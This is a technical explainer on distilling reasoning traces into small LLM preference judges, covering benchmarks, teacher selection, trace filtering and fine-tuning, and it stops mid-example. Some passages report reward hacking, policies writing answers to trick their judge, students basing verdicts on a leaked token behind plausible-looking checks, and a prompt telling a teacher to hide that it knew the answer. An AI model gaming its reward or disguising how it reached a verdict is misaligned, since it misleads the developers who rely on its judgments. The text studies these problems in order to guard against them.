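# Distilling Reasoning into Small LLM Preference Judges

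## What small preference judges are and what is distilled into them

A preference judge is a language model that takes a request and two candidate answers and outputs a verdict on which answer is better. Developers use these judges to compare chatbots, filter training data and reward other models during training. On hard questions, the most accurate judges have been large models that write out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict, which makes them expensive to run at volume. Developers use reasoning distillation to transfer some of that ability to a cheaper model. A large model writes out its reasoning on thousands of example pairs, and developers train a small model, typically with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), to reproduce that reasoning.

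### One pair, three kinds of judge

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how subtle the errors a judge must catch can be. The request is about Schrödinger's cat, and both answers describe a cat in a sealed box with a radioactive atom, both alive and dead until someone looks. Answer A correctly calls this an illustration of quantum superposition. Answer B is the same sentence, except that it wrongly says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". The request, the two answers and the label "A is better" together form a preference pair.

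A scalar reward model handles the pair by giving each answer a number. To build one, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *RewardBench*, developers take a language model, swap the layer that predicts the next word for a layer that outputs a single number, and train it on preference pairs until preferred answers get the higher numbers. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

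$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

On the cat pair, an 8-billion-parameter reward model gave A a score of 4.48 and B a score of 4.47. This ranking is correct, but the formula above converts the gap of 0.01 to a probability of just 50.25% that A is better. A longer version of B, with the same error and an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66 and beat the correct answer. A developer can't tell why from the score alone.

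An instruction-tuned judge is an ordinary chat model that can still generate text. Its prompt contains the request and both answers, and it outputs "A" or "B", perhaps after a sentence or two of comment. Developers may use the model as is (a prompted judge) or train it further on labelled pairs with no reasoning text (verdict-only fine-tuning). The two can differ greatly in accuracy, so a comparison against "an instruction-tuned judge" means little unless the reader knows which kind was used.

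The third kind of judge reasons at length before giving a verdict. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained a family of these with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They prompt the model to first sort the request into one of two types. If the request calls for maths, code or multi-step deduction, the model solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its own solution. If it is open-ended chat, the model writes a rubric (a weighted list of criteria), justifies it, and compares the answers on each criterion. On the cat pair, where a single word decides which answer is better, a useful trace would note before the verdict that one object in two states at once is superposition, while entanglement links the states of separate particles.

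The order matters because a language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. The model's working can therefore influence its verdict only if the working comes first. Researchers call this step-by-step working a chain of thought, and a reasoning trace is the chain of thought that leads up to a verdict.

### What the student copies

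In distillation, a student model learns to copy a teacher model, and a reasoning judge does this by learning to reproduce the teacher's written reasoning. Chen and colleagues build each training target by appending the correct label to a strong model's reasoning about a pair. They then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the student's parameters to make each token of the target more probable given the tokens before it. After enough examples, the student writes reasoning traces in the teacher's style. Verdict-only fine-tuning can use the same procedure with the label alone as the target.

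Distillation transfers only part of the teacher's ability. A student can learn to write "check the third step", but it has to do the checking with its own smaller network. If the teacher used knowledge of chemistry to catch an error, the student learns only the chemistry spelled out in the traces.

Reinforcement learning instead trains the student on its own outputs. The student writes a reasoning trace and a verdict for a pair with a known label, a program compares the verdict with the label, and training makes outputs with correct verdicts more probable. In RM-R1, the reward is +1 for a match and −1 for a miss. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because a mechanical check determines the reward. The check covers only the verdict, so a correct verdict gets the same reward whether the reasoning before it was good or bad. RM-R1 uses distillation first and then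 RLVR, while *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains judges of 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning only.

### Accuracy, and judging one answer or two

A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs on which its verdict matches the label:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs where verdict} = \text{label}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

How good a judge's score is depends on where the labels came from. Some labels record a checkable fact, such as which of two programs passes its tests, while others record people's preferences, and people disagree. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) cite agreement of only about 63% between annotators on a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic, and Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on older test sets of this sort at 60 to 70%. A judge that scores 68% on such data may have little left to gain,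 but the same score on pairs of right and wrong proofs would be poor.

Judges also differ in how many answers they handle at once. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) defines two formats. In pairwise judging, the judge takes a request with two answers and names the better one. In pointwise judging, which the paper calls direct assessment, the judge takes a request with one answer and gives it a score, in this case a whole number from 1 to 5. A scalar reward model is pointwise by design, and comparing two of its scores gives a pairwise verdict. Some judges mix the two formats. JudgeLRM, for example, takes both answers together but gives each a score from 1 to 10.

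To rank eight answers, a pointwise judge needs eight calls. A pairwise judge needs 28 to cover every pairing, or 56 if it judges each pair in both orders to guard against a preference for whichever answer comes first. Pointwise judging has no such order effect, but coarse scores produce ties. It is also harder for the model, which cannot find the decisive difference by comparing two answers. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in training data, where labelled answers to different requests differ in many ways at once, so the labels do not reveal which feature decided them.

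### What small judges are for

The oldest use of judges is evaluation, in which two chatbots answer the same requests and a judge counts the wins. Judges also score candidate training examples so that developers can discard the weak ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adds best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Zangooei and colleagues describe a newer role, in which a judge checks each step of an AI agent's work before the agent may proceed.

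Small judges are used most heavily as a reward during training. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, and the judge's verdicts on them determine how the policy's parameters change. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested judges with 4 billion parameters this way. It found that, when judges output only an answer and no reasoning, policies rewarded by a trained judge peaked at 961 points on an Elo scale (the kind of rating used for chess players), compared with 476 for policies rewarded by an off-the-shelf model of the same size.

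Size matters in all of these uses because the judge is called many times and somebody is usually waiting for the result. If a training run has 40,000 requests and the policy writes eight answers to each, one pass takes 320,000 pointwise judgments, and the policy can't learn from a batch of answers until the judge has scored them. When an agent pauses for the judge at every step, its users experience the delay. A small judge can also run on the developer's own machines, which keeps private data in-house and prevents a provider from changing the model unexpectedly.

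A small judge need not be worse than a large one if its task is narrow. Zangooei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, separately for each of six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer contains a hallucination. It averaged 90.4 on macro-F1, a measure that weights both classes equally, while Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 reached 78.6 and 76.1 with prompting alone. Part of that gap surely comes from the small model having learned how each dataset separates yes from no, which the prompted models had to guess. But a developer with a fixed standard to enforce needs a judge that has learned that standard.

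### From GPT-4's verdicts to long reasoning traces

The first generation of small judges learned from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) gathered 105,000 requests, drew pairs of answers from 11 open models, and had GPT-4 score both answers and explain the scores. They fine-tuned models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 100,000 of these judgments. On held-out pairs, the 7B judge agreed with GPT-4 81% of the time and the 33B judge 89%. The 7B judge could judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 GPUs, or about 0.3 GPU-seconds per pair.

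JudgeLM writes its scores before its reasons, which are optional. This makes it faster, but the reasons cannot inform the verdict at inference. The Prometheus judges write their explanations before their verdicts. *Prometheus* (2023) introduced training data with thousands of custom scoring rubrics, and the resulting model's scores correlated with human scores about as well as GPT-4's did. For *Prometheus 2*, Kim and colleagues added 200,000 pairwise examples in which GPT-4 described the similarities and differences between two answers. They trained one copy of a model on pointwise data and another on pairwise data, then averaged their parameters to produce a judge that could do both tasks. On one benchmark, the 7B judge's scores had a correlation of 0.545 with human scores, compared with 0.377 for the prompted chat model from the same 7B family and 0.679 for GPT-4.

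These judges were already distilled, and Prometheus 2 was even distilling written feedback, but they lacked practice on hard cases. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested them on pairs where one answer was subtly but objectively wrong. A judge had to give the same verdict when the answers swapped places. Under this rule, Prometheus 2 at 7B got 34.9% of the pairs right and JudgeLM-7B got 25.1%. Tan and colleagues note that the usual preference datasets have too few challenging examples to improve a judge's reasoning.

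The same tests suggest that more reasoning could improve judges. With the same judging prompt, GPT-4o scored 56.6%, while DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to write long chains of thought, scored 73.1%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its low reasoning setting and 80.9% at its high one. The o3-mini comparison is stronger evidence because only the reasoning effort changed.

Judges built on long reasoning followed in 2025. For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues collected about 8,700 traces from OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, less than a tenth the size of JudgeLM's dataset. They also built versions on the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, small models that already had R1's general reasoning distilled into them. For *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model as the teacher. They prompted it to set out the strengths and weaknesses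 of each answer and kept only the judgments whose verdict matched the known label. That teacher is not a long-reasoning model, so "distilled reasoning" covers traces of quite different length and depth. By October 2026 work had moved on to on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student has written. *RM-OPD* (2026) applies this method to judges and compares the result with 7B judges that include RM-R1, JudgeLRM and CompassJudger-2.

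### The benchmarks

Five public test sets come up again and again in this literature, and their scores are not interchangeable.

RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 pairs of answers in four sections: ordinary chat, chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning (maths and code). Some of the chat pairs match a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's, so a judge can pick the right one on polish alone. Tan and colleagues found top scores of 97% on RewardBench's maths and code portions and suspected that related data had leaked into the judges' training sets.

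RewardBench 2 is the successor to RewardBench, and judges score about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, staying on topic, and "ties", where several answers are equally valid. Outside the ties domain, a judge must pick the one good answer out of four. About 70% of the prompts are real user requests that had not appeared in earlier test sets.

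RM-Bench, the source of the cat example, tests whether a judge's choices depend on substance or style. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard" accuracy covers the comparisons where the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. In 2024, a leading reward model scored 46.6% on these, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

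*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) favors breadth over difficulty. It covers 49 helpfulness and harmlessness scenarios drawn from real requests, with 17,131 pairs by the counts in its appendix. It also includes 3,786 lists of at least three answers, in which a judge must rank the best answer above all the others. GPT-4 supplied the labels. In a sample of 200 pairs, human annotators agreed with them 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness, so a judge that scores very high is partly matching GPT-4's preferences.

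JudgeBench takes difficult questions with known answers, in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and pairs a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model, so the two differ little in style. It has 350 pairs of responses from GPT-4o and 270 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some later studies use all 620. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the correct response both times, or once with a tie the other time. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as chance, which is correct for a scalar reward model because its scores do not depend on order. But a pairwise judge that chose at random each time would be right both times on only 25% of pairs, and one that always chose the first response would score zero. JudgeLM-7B's 25.1% is about what random choice would give, while a pairwise judge at 45% has learned something despite scoring below 50%.

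| Benchmark | Size | Chance level | Leading score in 2024–25 tables | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | 50% | 95.1 (INF-ORM, 70B scalar model) | Chen and colleagues, RM-R1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | 25%, except ties | 84.1 (Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B scalar model) | Malik and colleagues |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | 50% | 83.9 (RM-R1, 32B reasoning judge) | Chen and colleagues, RM-R1 |
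| RMB | 17,131 pairs and 3,786 lists | 50% on pairs, at most 33% on lists | 73.8 (GPT-4o, prompted) | Chen and colleagues, RM-R1 |
| JudgeBench | 350 or 620 pairs | 25% for pairwise judges, 50% for scalar models | 80.9 (o3-mini, high reasoning effort, 350 pairs) | Tan and colleagues |

The leading scores predate the current frontier models and are best read as a lower bound for late 2026. No one kind of judge leads on every benchmark. An 8B scalar model, which outputs only a score, led RewardBench 2, ahead of a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5, while reasoning judges led on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which give more weight to maths, code and logic. The newest judges are agentic, meaning they work through several steps and may call tools such as a code interpreter. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (November 2026), a survey, found that only one of them, TIR-Judge, clearly beat non-agentic reasoning judges on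 RM-Bench.

The same verdicts from a judge can score many points higher or lower depending on which parts of a benchmark a paper includes, so comparing scores across papers requires checking what each one ran. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has an overall RMB score of 49.0 in Zhou and colleagues' table and 66.0 in Zhang and colleagues'. The higher figure is close to the model's score on the pairs alone, so Zhang and colleagues probably left out the lists. *RM-OPD* reports 2,171 pairs for RewardBench, which matches that benchmark's maths, code and safety portions, and 163 for JudgeBench, which matches its maths and coding portions.

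## Choosing a teacher and producing its reasoning traces

A trace set is a collection of training examples, each pairing a judge's input (a request with one or two answers) with the reasoning and verdict that the student should learn to write. To build one, a developer selects and cleans preference pairs, prompts a teacher to judge each pair, and compares the teacher's verdicts with the labels. The developer then repairs or drops the failures and puts the remaining traces into a fixed format. Mistakes at any step are hard to find afterwards because a bad trace usually reads as fluently as a good one.

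### Choosing and cleaning the pairs

For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues pooled about 72,000 pairs from three public datasets and used about 8,700 of them (roughly 12%) for distillation. The largest source was Skywork Reward Preference, a mixture of chat, safety, maths and code. They added 10,000 maths pairs and 8,000 coding pairs, bringing reasoning tasks to about two-thirds of the pool. Another 8,500 pairs target length bias, the tendency of judges to prefer the longer answer.

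Preference data can contain cues that reveal which answer was labelled as better. For the coding pairs, a model inserted bugs into working programs, and comments about the errors were then removed because they would have shown a judge which version was broken. The Skywork data had a worse leak. In its magpie_ultra subset, the rejected answers consistently contained a special chat-formatting token that opens a speaker's turn, and the accepted answers did not. The rejected answers also tended to run over several turns, while the accepted ones had a single turn. Chen and colleagues removed the whole subset, which made up about 30% of Skywork and covered mainly maths and code.

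If they had kept it, a student could have got those pairs right just by looking for the marker. Asking for reasoning would not have prevented this, since a student can learn to write plausible checks and still base its verdict on the marker. RLVR would have reinforced this shortcut, because its reward depends only on the verdict. The judge would have scored very well on held-out pairs from the same subset but badly on real maths and code, where neither answer contains the marker.

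Before paying for a teacher's traces, developers can screen for such leaks by training a small classifier on surface features alone, such as length, number of turns and unusual tokens. If it predicts the labels with much better than 50% accuracy, the pairs need a closer look.

### Prompting the teacher

RM-R1 prompts the model to solve "reasoning" tasks itself before comparing the answers. For "chat" tasks, the model first writes a weighted rubric. Questions that need specialist knowledge count as reasoning, while factual conversation, stylistic rewrites and safety questions count as chat.

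In both cases the model has to quote or paraphrase the answers inside labelled tags, which ties its comments to specific text. The model then gives its verdict, A or B, in a fixed format that a program can read.

A model that solves the problem first can check the answers against its own solution. Writing the rubric first makes it harder to choose criteria that favour a particular answer. Both safeguards are incomplete because the prompt already contains both answers when the model starts writing, and a confident wrong answer can still influence its solution.

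Chen and colleagues illustrate the format with the request "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". The example is the output of a trained 14B judge, not a teacher, but it has the structure that the judge learned from the traces. Answer A is a bare list of 11 symptoms. Answer B explains the disease, describes seven symptoms and recommends seeing a healthcare provider. The judge classified the request as chat and weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. Its accuracy assessment criticized A for including skin lesions and vision loss, which it described as not typical of the disease. It chose B, which Chen and colleagues mark as correct.

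A second judge, trained by reinforcement learning without distillation, weighted relevance at 40% and comprehensiveness and clarity at 30% each. It chose A, citing its range and tidy layout, but did not check whether the symptoms were right. Chen and colleagues attribute the first judge's better rubric to knowledge gained from distillation, though a single example can't establish that.

The winning trace also contains a medical mistake about vision loss, which is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease because the misshapen cells can block blood vessels in the retina. Answer A also lists jaundice and swollen hands and feet, two well-known signs that B leaves out. The rubric was sensible and the verdict matched the label, but part of the reasoning between them was wrong, and a filter that checks only verdicts would keep this trace.

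### Checking verdicts, repairing failures and formatting

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first draft of every RM-R1 trace. About 25% of the drafts reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat tasks. For each of these, Chen and colleagues gave o3 the original prompt, Claude's trace and the correct label, and o3 wrote a new trace ending in that label. If the 25% rate held across the final set, o3 wrote about 2,200 of the 8,700 traces.

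They chose this order after reading the two models' outputs. Claude did well on easier tasks, and its outputs took safety into account. o3 did better on hard tasks, but its outputs tended to favor helpfulness over safety, so they used it only where Claude had failed.

The paper describes the recipe in two ways, which may produce quite different data for anyone reproducing it. In the main text, the teacher justifies why the labelled answer is better, as if it always saw the label. The appendix gives the two-stage process above, whose 25% error rate makes sense only if Claude judged without the label.

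The last step is to turn each trace into a training target, with the label after the reasoning. Stray text is a risk because a verdict checker examines only the verdict, while SFT trains the student on every token. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) gives two examples from tasks other than judging. In one, a correct Python program followed by unrelated text passed the filter because the checker extracted only the code. In the other, a solution to a maths problem about painting a wall reached the right answer, 1/5, and then continued with a discussion of spelling.

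For a judge, the developer can require exactly one verdict per trace, cut anything after it, and drop traces that hit the length limit or in which the teacher mentions having seen a label. Shuffling which answer comes first also helps, so that "A" is not the right verdict more often than "B".

### One model as both teacher and standard

RM-R1 depends on labels from existing datasets, and some of those labels are wrong or debatable. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by treating the scores of one model, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, as the truth. The model scores all the training answers and also grades the finished judges and the policies trained with them. The study used this setup to allow a controlled comparison of two judges that learn from the same standard and differ only in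 how they were trained.

Liu and colleagues took 100,000 pairs of answers, written by a pool of models, from the preference mixture released with Tulu 3, an open project for training chat models. gpt-oss-120b judges each answer on its own (pointwise). It reads the request and the answer, reasons at its "high" effort setting, and gives a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Filtering left about 164,000 examples. The prompt has rules on following instructions precisely, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. Liu and colleagues also added a rule and some formatting safeguards against answers written to trick the judge, because policies in an early trial had started to produce them.

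The students are Qwen3 models, which can run with or without reasoning. The non-reasoning judges have 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters and learn by SFT to output the score directly (verdict-only fine-tuning). The reasoning judges have 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters and learn by SFT to write gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then its score.

The reasoning judges then go through reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This algorithm samples several outputs for the same input, here eight, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more probable. If the true score is $s$ and the judge predicts $\hat{s}$, the reward is

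$$r = \frac{81 - (\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

where 81 is the largest possible squared error. A judge that is off by one point still earns 0.99, and one that is off by five earns 0.69. An output without a valid score earns −1.

Liu and colleagues measure each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 held-out examples, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. They report alpha multiplied by 100. They also use each judge as the reward for training policies that start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The policies train for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 requests that the judges did not train on. The reward is the judge's expected score, which is the average of the ten possible scores weighted by the probability the judge gives each. gpt-oss-120b then grades the policies' answers to 1,000 further requests.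 If a policy's score from its own judge rises while its score from gpt-oss-120b falls, the policy is reward hacking.

Four variations test which parts of the recipe matter:

- Reasoning judges at 4B and 8B that skip distillation and learn by reinforcement learning only.
- A 14B non-reasoning judge that receives rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b for each request.
- 8B judges that learn from traces written at low or medium effort. Liu and colleagues kept only the examples where the shorter reasoning led to the same score as the high-effort run, which left about 125,000 low-effort and 165,000 medium-effort traces.
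- Pairwise 8B judges, which reward an answer by its win rate against the other answers in its group. Policy training took about six times as long with these.

The design removes label noise, but it makes every blind spot of gpt-oss-120b part of the standard. High agreement in this study means that a judge imitates gpt-oss-120b well, but it does not directly measure agreement with people.

### Richer traces from the same pairs

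A developer can also try to get better traces out of the same teacher. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Crowd Comparative Reasoning*, observed that weak judgments tend to fix on a few details and stop early. Their method makes GPT-4o look at more of them:

1. A range of models, from a 0.5B Qwen model up to GPT-4o, write extra answers to the request. These are the "crowd".
2. GPT-4o compares answer A with each crowd answer, then does the same for answer B.
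3. The method keeps the comparisons that A or B lost, because criticism tends to be more specific than praise. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, deletes the verdicts from them.
4. GPT-4o judges A against B with these criticisms in its prompt, under instructions not to mention them.

In one example, the request is to classify a tweet that says "I'm so thankful for all the wonderful people in my life". Answer A says "positive" and justifies this by quoting "grateful" and "amazing experiences", which are not in the tweet. Answer B just says "positive". With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o praised A's explanation and chose A. A comparison with a crowd answer exposed the invented quotations, and GPT-4o then chose B.

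Zhang and colleagues tested the traces as training data by fine-tuning two base models on GPT-4o's judgments of pairs from the Tulu 3 mixture. The table gives average accuracy over five test sets, including RewardBench and JudgeBench.

| Student | Number of traces | Ordinary traces | Richer traces | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30,000 | 60.3 | 61.1 | 0.8 |
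| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 | 56.6 | 57.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30,000 | 61.1 | 63.0 | 1.9 |

Three of the four gains are small. More than a third of the 3.5-point gain comes from JudgeBench, where both Llama judges fell to about 50% when the number of traces tripled, so the average behind that gain looks unstable. The paper's introduction gives the Qwen student's improvement as 4.5 to 5.6 points, but no comparison at equal trace counts comes close to that. Training on 60,000 traces of both kinds did score 66.7, which is 5.6 points above training on the 30,000 ordinary traces, but it also used twice as much data.

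Some of the students' gain from the richer traces may come from fewer wrong verdicts rather than from the extra detail. Zhang and colleagues do not describe removing traces with wrong verdicts, and the richer set probably contains fewer of them. Across the five test sets, GPT-4o itself was right 73.6% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 80.3% with 16 crowd judgments. Filtering both sets by verdict before training would separate the two effects. It would also show whether the method is worth the many extra teacher calls that each trace takes.

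### Dropping wrong traces or rewriting them

The simplest way to handle a trace with the wrong verdict is to discard it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) does this for ReVeR, a 4B judge. The teacher, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes a rubric from the request alone and then scores each answer in a separate session, without seeing the label or the other answer. A pair stays in the set only if the preferred answer gets the higher score. Of 41,388 pairs, 30,310 (73.2%) passed. In about three-quarters of the discarded pairs, the teacher scored the non-preferred answer higher, and most of the rest were ties.

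Liu and Wang argue that a student can reproduce a trace only from information in its own input. If the teacher could see the label while reasoning, it was doing a task that the student will never face. By the same logic, the crowd comparisons are a milder problem, since the student has to find details that the teacher got from its prompt. ReVeR was more accurate on average than 8B pairwise rubric judges, but it also runs code to check features such as word counts, so the result can't be credited to the filtering alone.

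Filtering traces by verdict is less effective for judging than for maths, because a guess between two answers is right half the time, while a maths answer is hard to guess. Suppose a teacher understands half the pairs and guesses on the rest. It will match 75% of the labels, the same rate as Claude in RM-R1, and a third of the traces that pass will be lucky guesses. Sampling again until the verdict is right makes this worse, because four guesses include at least one correct verdict 94% of the time. Requiring the right verdict in both answer orders cuts the share of lucky guesses in this example from a third to a fifth. Real teachers don't divide so neatly into understanding and guessing, so these figures are only illustrative.

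Dropping the teacher's failed traces also removes hard pairs, which is the best argument for rewriting those traces instead. But a model that knows the answer may write a justification for it, and the student may then learn to justify instead of judge.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured this harm in maths. Qwen3-8B wrote two sets of solutions to the same 935 problems. For one set it was given only the problem, and for the other it was also given the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. Lee and colleagues kept only correct solutions and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on each set. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, about the same as the original model. The other copy scored 78.9%.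 On harder olympiad problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%.

The rewritten solutions stated the final answer in the first fifth of the reasoning 47% of the time, compared with 27% for solutions written without seeing the answer, and the student learned to state answers early too. Most of the loss came from instructing the model to argue towards the answer. The loss fell from 16.2 points to 4.3 when the model could see the answer but had to derive it first, and to about one point with more neutral instructions.

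These results apply only partly to RM-R1. Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice questions, and a verdict is likewise a choice between two options. Most of Claude's failures were on chat tasks, which involve no derivation. But when a judge has to solve a maths or coding problem before comparing the answers, it is doing what Lee and colleagues tested, so using a rewritten trace is a risk.

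Wrong labels are another problem for rewriting, and probably a bigger one on chat tasks. In an experiment in *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), the teacher received a randomly chosen wrong answer in place of the correct one and repeated it 59.1% of the time, about 46 points above chance. A rewriting model given a mistaken preference label will likewise often produce a fluent defence of the worse answer. Labels are also more likely to be wrong on pairs where a strong teacher disagrees with them. RM-R1 rewrote traces to support the labels on these pairs, whereas dropping the pairs would have removed some of the errors.

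Researchers have tried several ways to keep the hard cases without the damage. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) includes a prompt, close to RM-R1's o3 step, that gives the teacher its own wrong reasoning and the correct option. The teacher continues that reasoning by correcting it, so the student sees both the error and the correction. The paper also includes a prompt that instructs the teacher to write as if it were solving the question from scratch, with natural uncertainty, and to hide that it knew the answer. This could simply make it harder to detect that the reasoning was written to justify a known answer.

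*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) has the teacher outline the reasoning before filling it in. *HEAL* (2026) gives the teacher the answer as a hint, filters the results, and uses GPT-5.4 to check a sample for valid logic.

A developer can also grade the reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) warns that judges can pick the right label for the wrong reasons, as the sickle-cell judge partly did. *Judging the Justification* (2026) samples several judgments of the same pair and, among those with the correct verdict, trains the judge to prefer the better-justified ones. This raised accuracy by up to 14.8 points when verdicts counted as correct only if they stayed correct after the order of the answers was swapped. A developer could use the same grading to choose which of several teacher traces to keep.

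For most projects, the sensible default is to generate traces without showing the teacher the label, drop the pairs where its verdict disagrees with the label, and read a sample of the dropped pairs by hand. If many are mislabelled, dropping them was right. If they are hard but correctly labelled, a second teacher can try them, also without the label. RM-R1 showed the label to o3, the stronger model it used for these pairs, but could have first asked o3 to judge them without it.

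### A few thousand traces or a hundred thousand

RM-R1 used 8,700 traces and Liu and colleagues used 164,000, but these sizes can't be compared directly because the traces served different purposes. RM-R1 used distillation to teach a way of judging and left most of its pairs for reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues wanted students that matched one teacher's scores as closely as possible.

*Crowd Comparative Reasoning* has the most useful numbers here because it varied the amount of data while keeping the teacher and students fixed. Tripling the ordinary traces from 10,000 to 30,000 raised average accuracy by 4.5 points for the Qwen student and 2.6 for the Llama student. Switching to richer traces without changing the count raised it by 0.8 to 3.5 points. Tripling the richer traces raised it by 5.6 points for Qwen but did not raise it for Llama.

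A developer with a fixed budget should probably buy more ordinary traces before paying for elaborate ones, at least up to a few tens of thousands. This advice rests on four runs, which are too few to show where additional traces stop improving accuracy. To check this for a particular task, a developer can train on a quarter, half and all of a first batch, and order more only if accuracy is still rising.

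### Open and closed teachers

The best closed models are often the most accurate judges, but their developers may not show how they reason. OpenAI, for example, does not release o3's raw chain of thought. Chen and colleagues collected the judgments o3 wrote in reply to their prompt, after its hidden reasoning. A student trained on these judgments learns from finished write-ups that leave out the false starts and checks behind them. Liu and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b partly because its reasoning tokens are readable, and trained their students on them.

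Several projects try to work around hidden reasoning. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes Trace Inversion, which trains a model on an open model's visible reasoning, then uses the trained model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from questions and a closed model's final answers. *TraceForge* (2026) tests whether traces written in the style of the student's model family teach better than the teacher's originals. Both methods write reasoning for an answer that is already fixed, so the risk Lee and colleagues identified may apply to them too.

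Changing the style of a trace can also change its content. In *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase Polish reasoning traces into childlike language and told it to preserve the train of thought. The share of valid steps fell from 94% to 66%, and an 8B student trained on the paraphrases averaged 40.5% accuracy, compared with 51.3% when trained on the original traces.

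A reasoning teacher may be worth using even when the student never sees the reasoning. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained a 0.6B model to summarise news, using only the final outputs of an 8B reasoning model. The student closed 58% of the gap to its teacher in summary quality. A student trained with a non-reasoning teacher of the same size was no better than the untrained model. However, the reasoning teacher's students invented more details on 22 short articles. Summarising is a different task from judging, so these results are only a hint about how to choose a judge's teacher.

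Commercial providers' terms have commonly barred customers from using outputs to train competing models. Such terms may allow a judge that ranks a company's own support replies but not one released for general use, so developers should read the current terms before generating traces. Open models have licences too, but a developer can keep a copy of the weights and produce more traces from the same teacher a year later, whereas a closed model may have changed or disappeared by then.

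An open reasoning model is therefore the safer first choice for a new trace set. A closed model is worth the trouble if it is clearly more accurate on a sample of the developer's own pairs. It also helps to choose a teacher from a different model family than the student. Liu and colleagues rejected Qwen3 as a teacher because their students were Qwen3 models, which could have biased the comparison.

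## Choosing the small model and fine-tuning it on the traces

Once the traces are ready, the developer chooses a student model and trains it to reproduce them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It is harder to decide which model to start from and how small it can be, and to tell when a judge has learned the style of the traces without learning to judge well.

### What the loss rewards

A training target is a sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, made up of the trace, the verdict and a token that marks the end. For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues minimise this loss over all the targets:

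$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log r_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request with its two answers, and $r_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that a student with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the target token $y_t$, given $x$ and the earlier target tokens. A target token adds almost nothing to the loss when this probability is close to 1, and adds more as the probability falls. The loss excludes the tokens of $x$, so the student does not learn to write requests or answers.

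Suppose the whole target for the Schrödinger's cat pair is "B names wrong concept", followed by the verdict "A". The probabilities below are invented.

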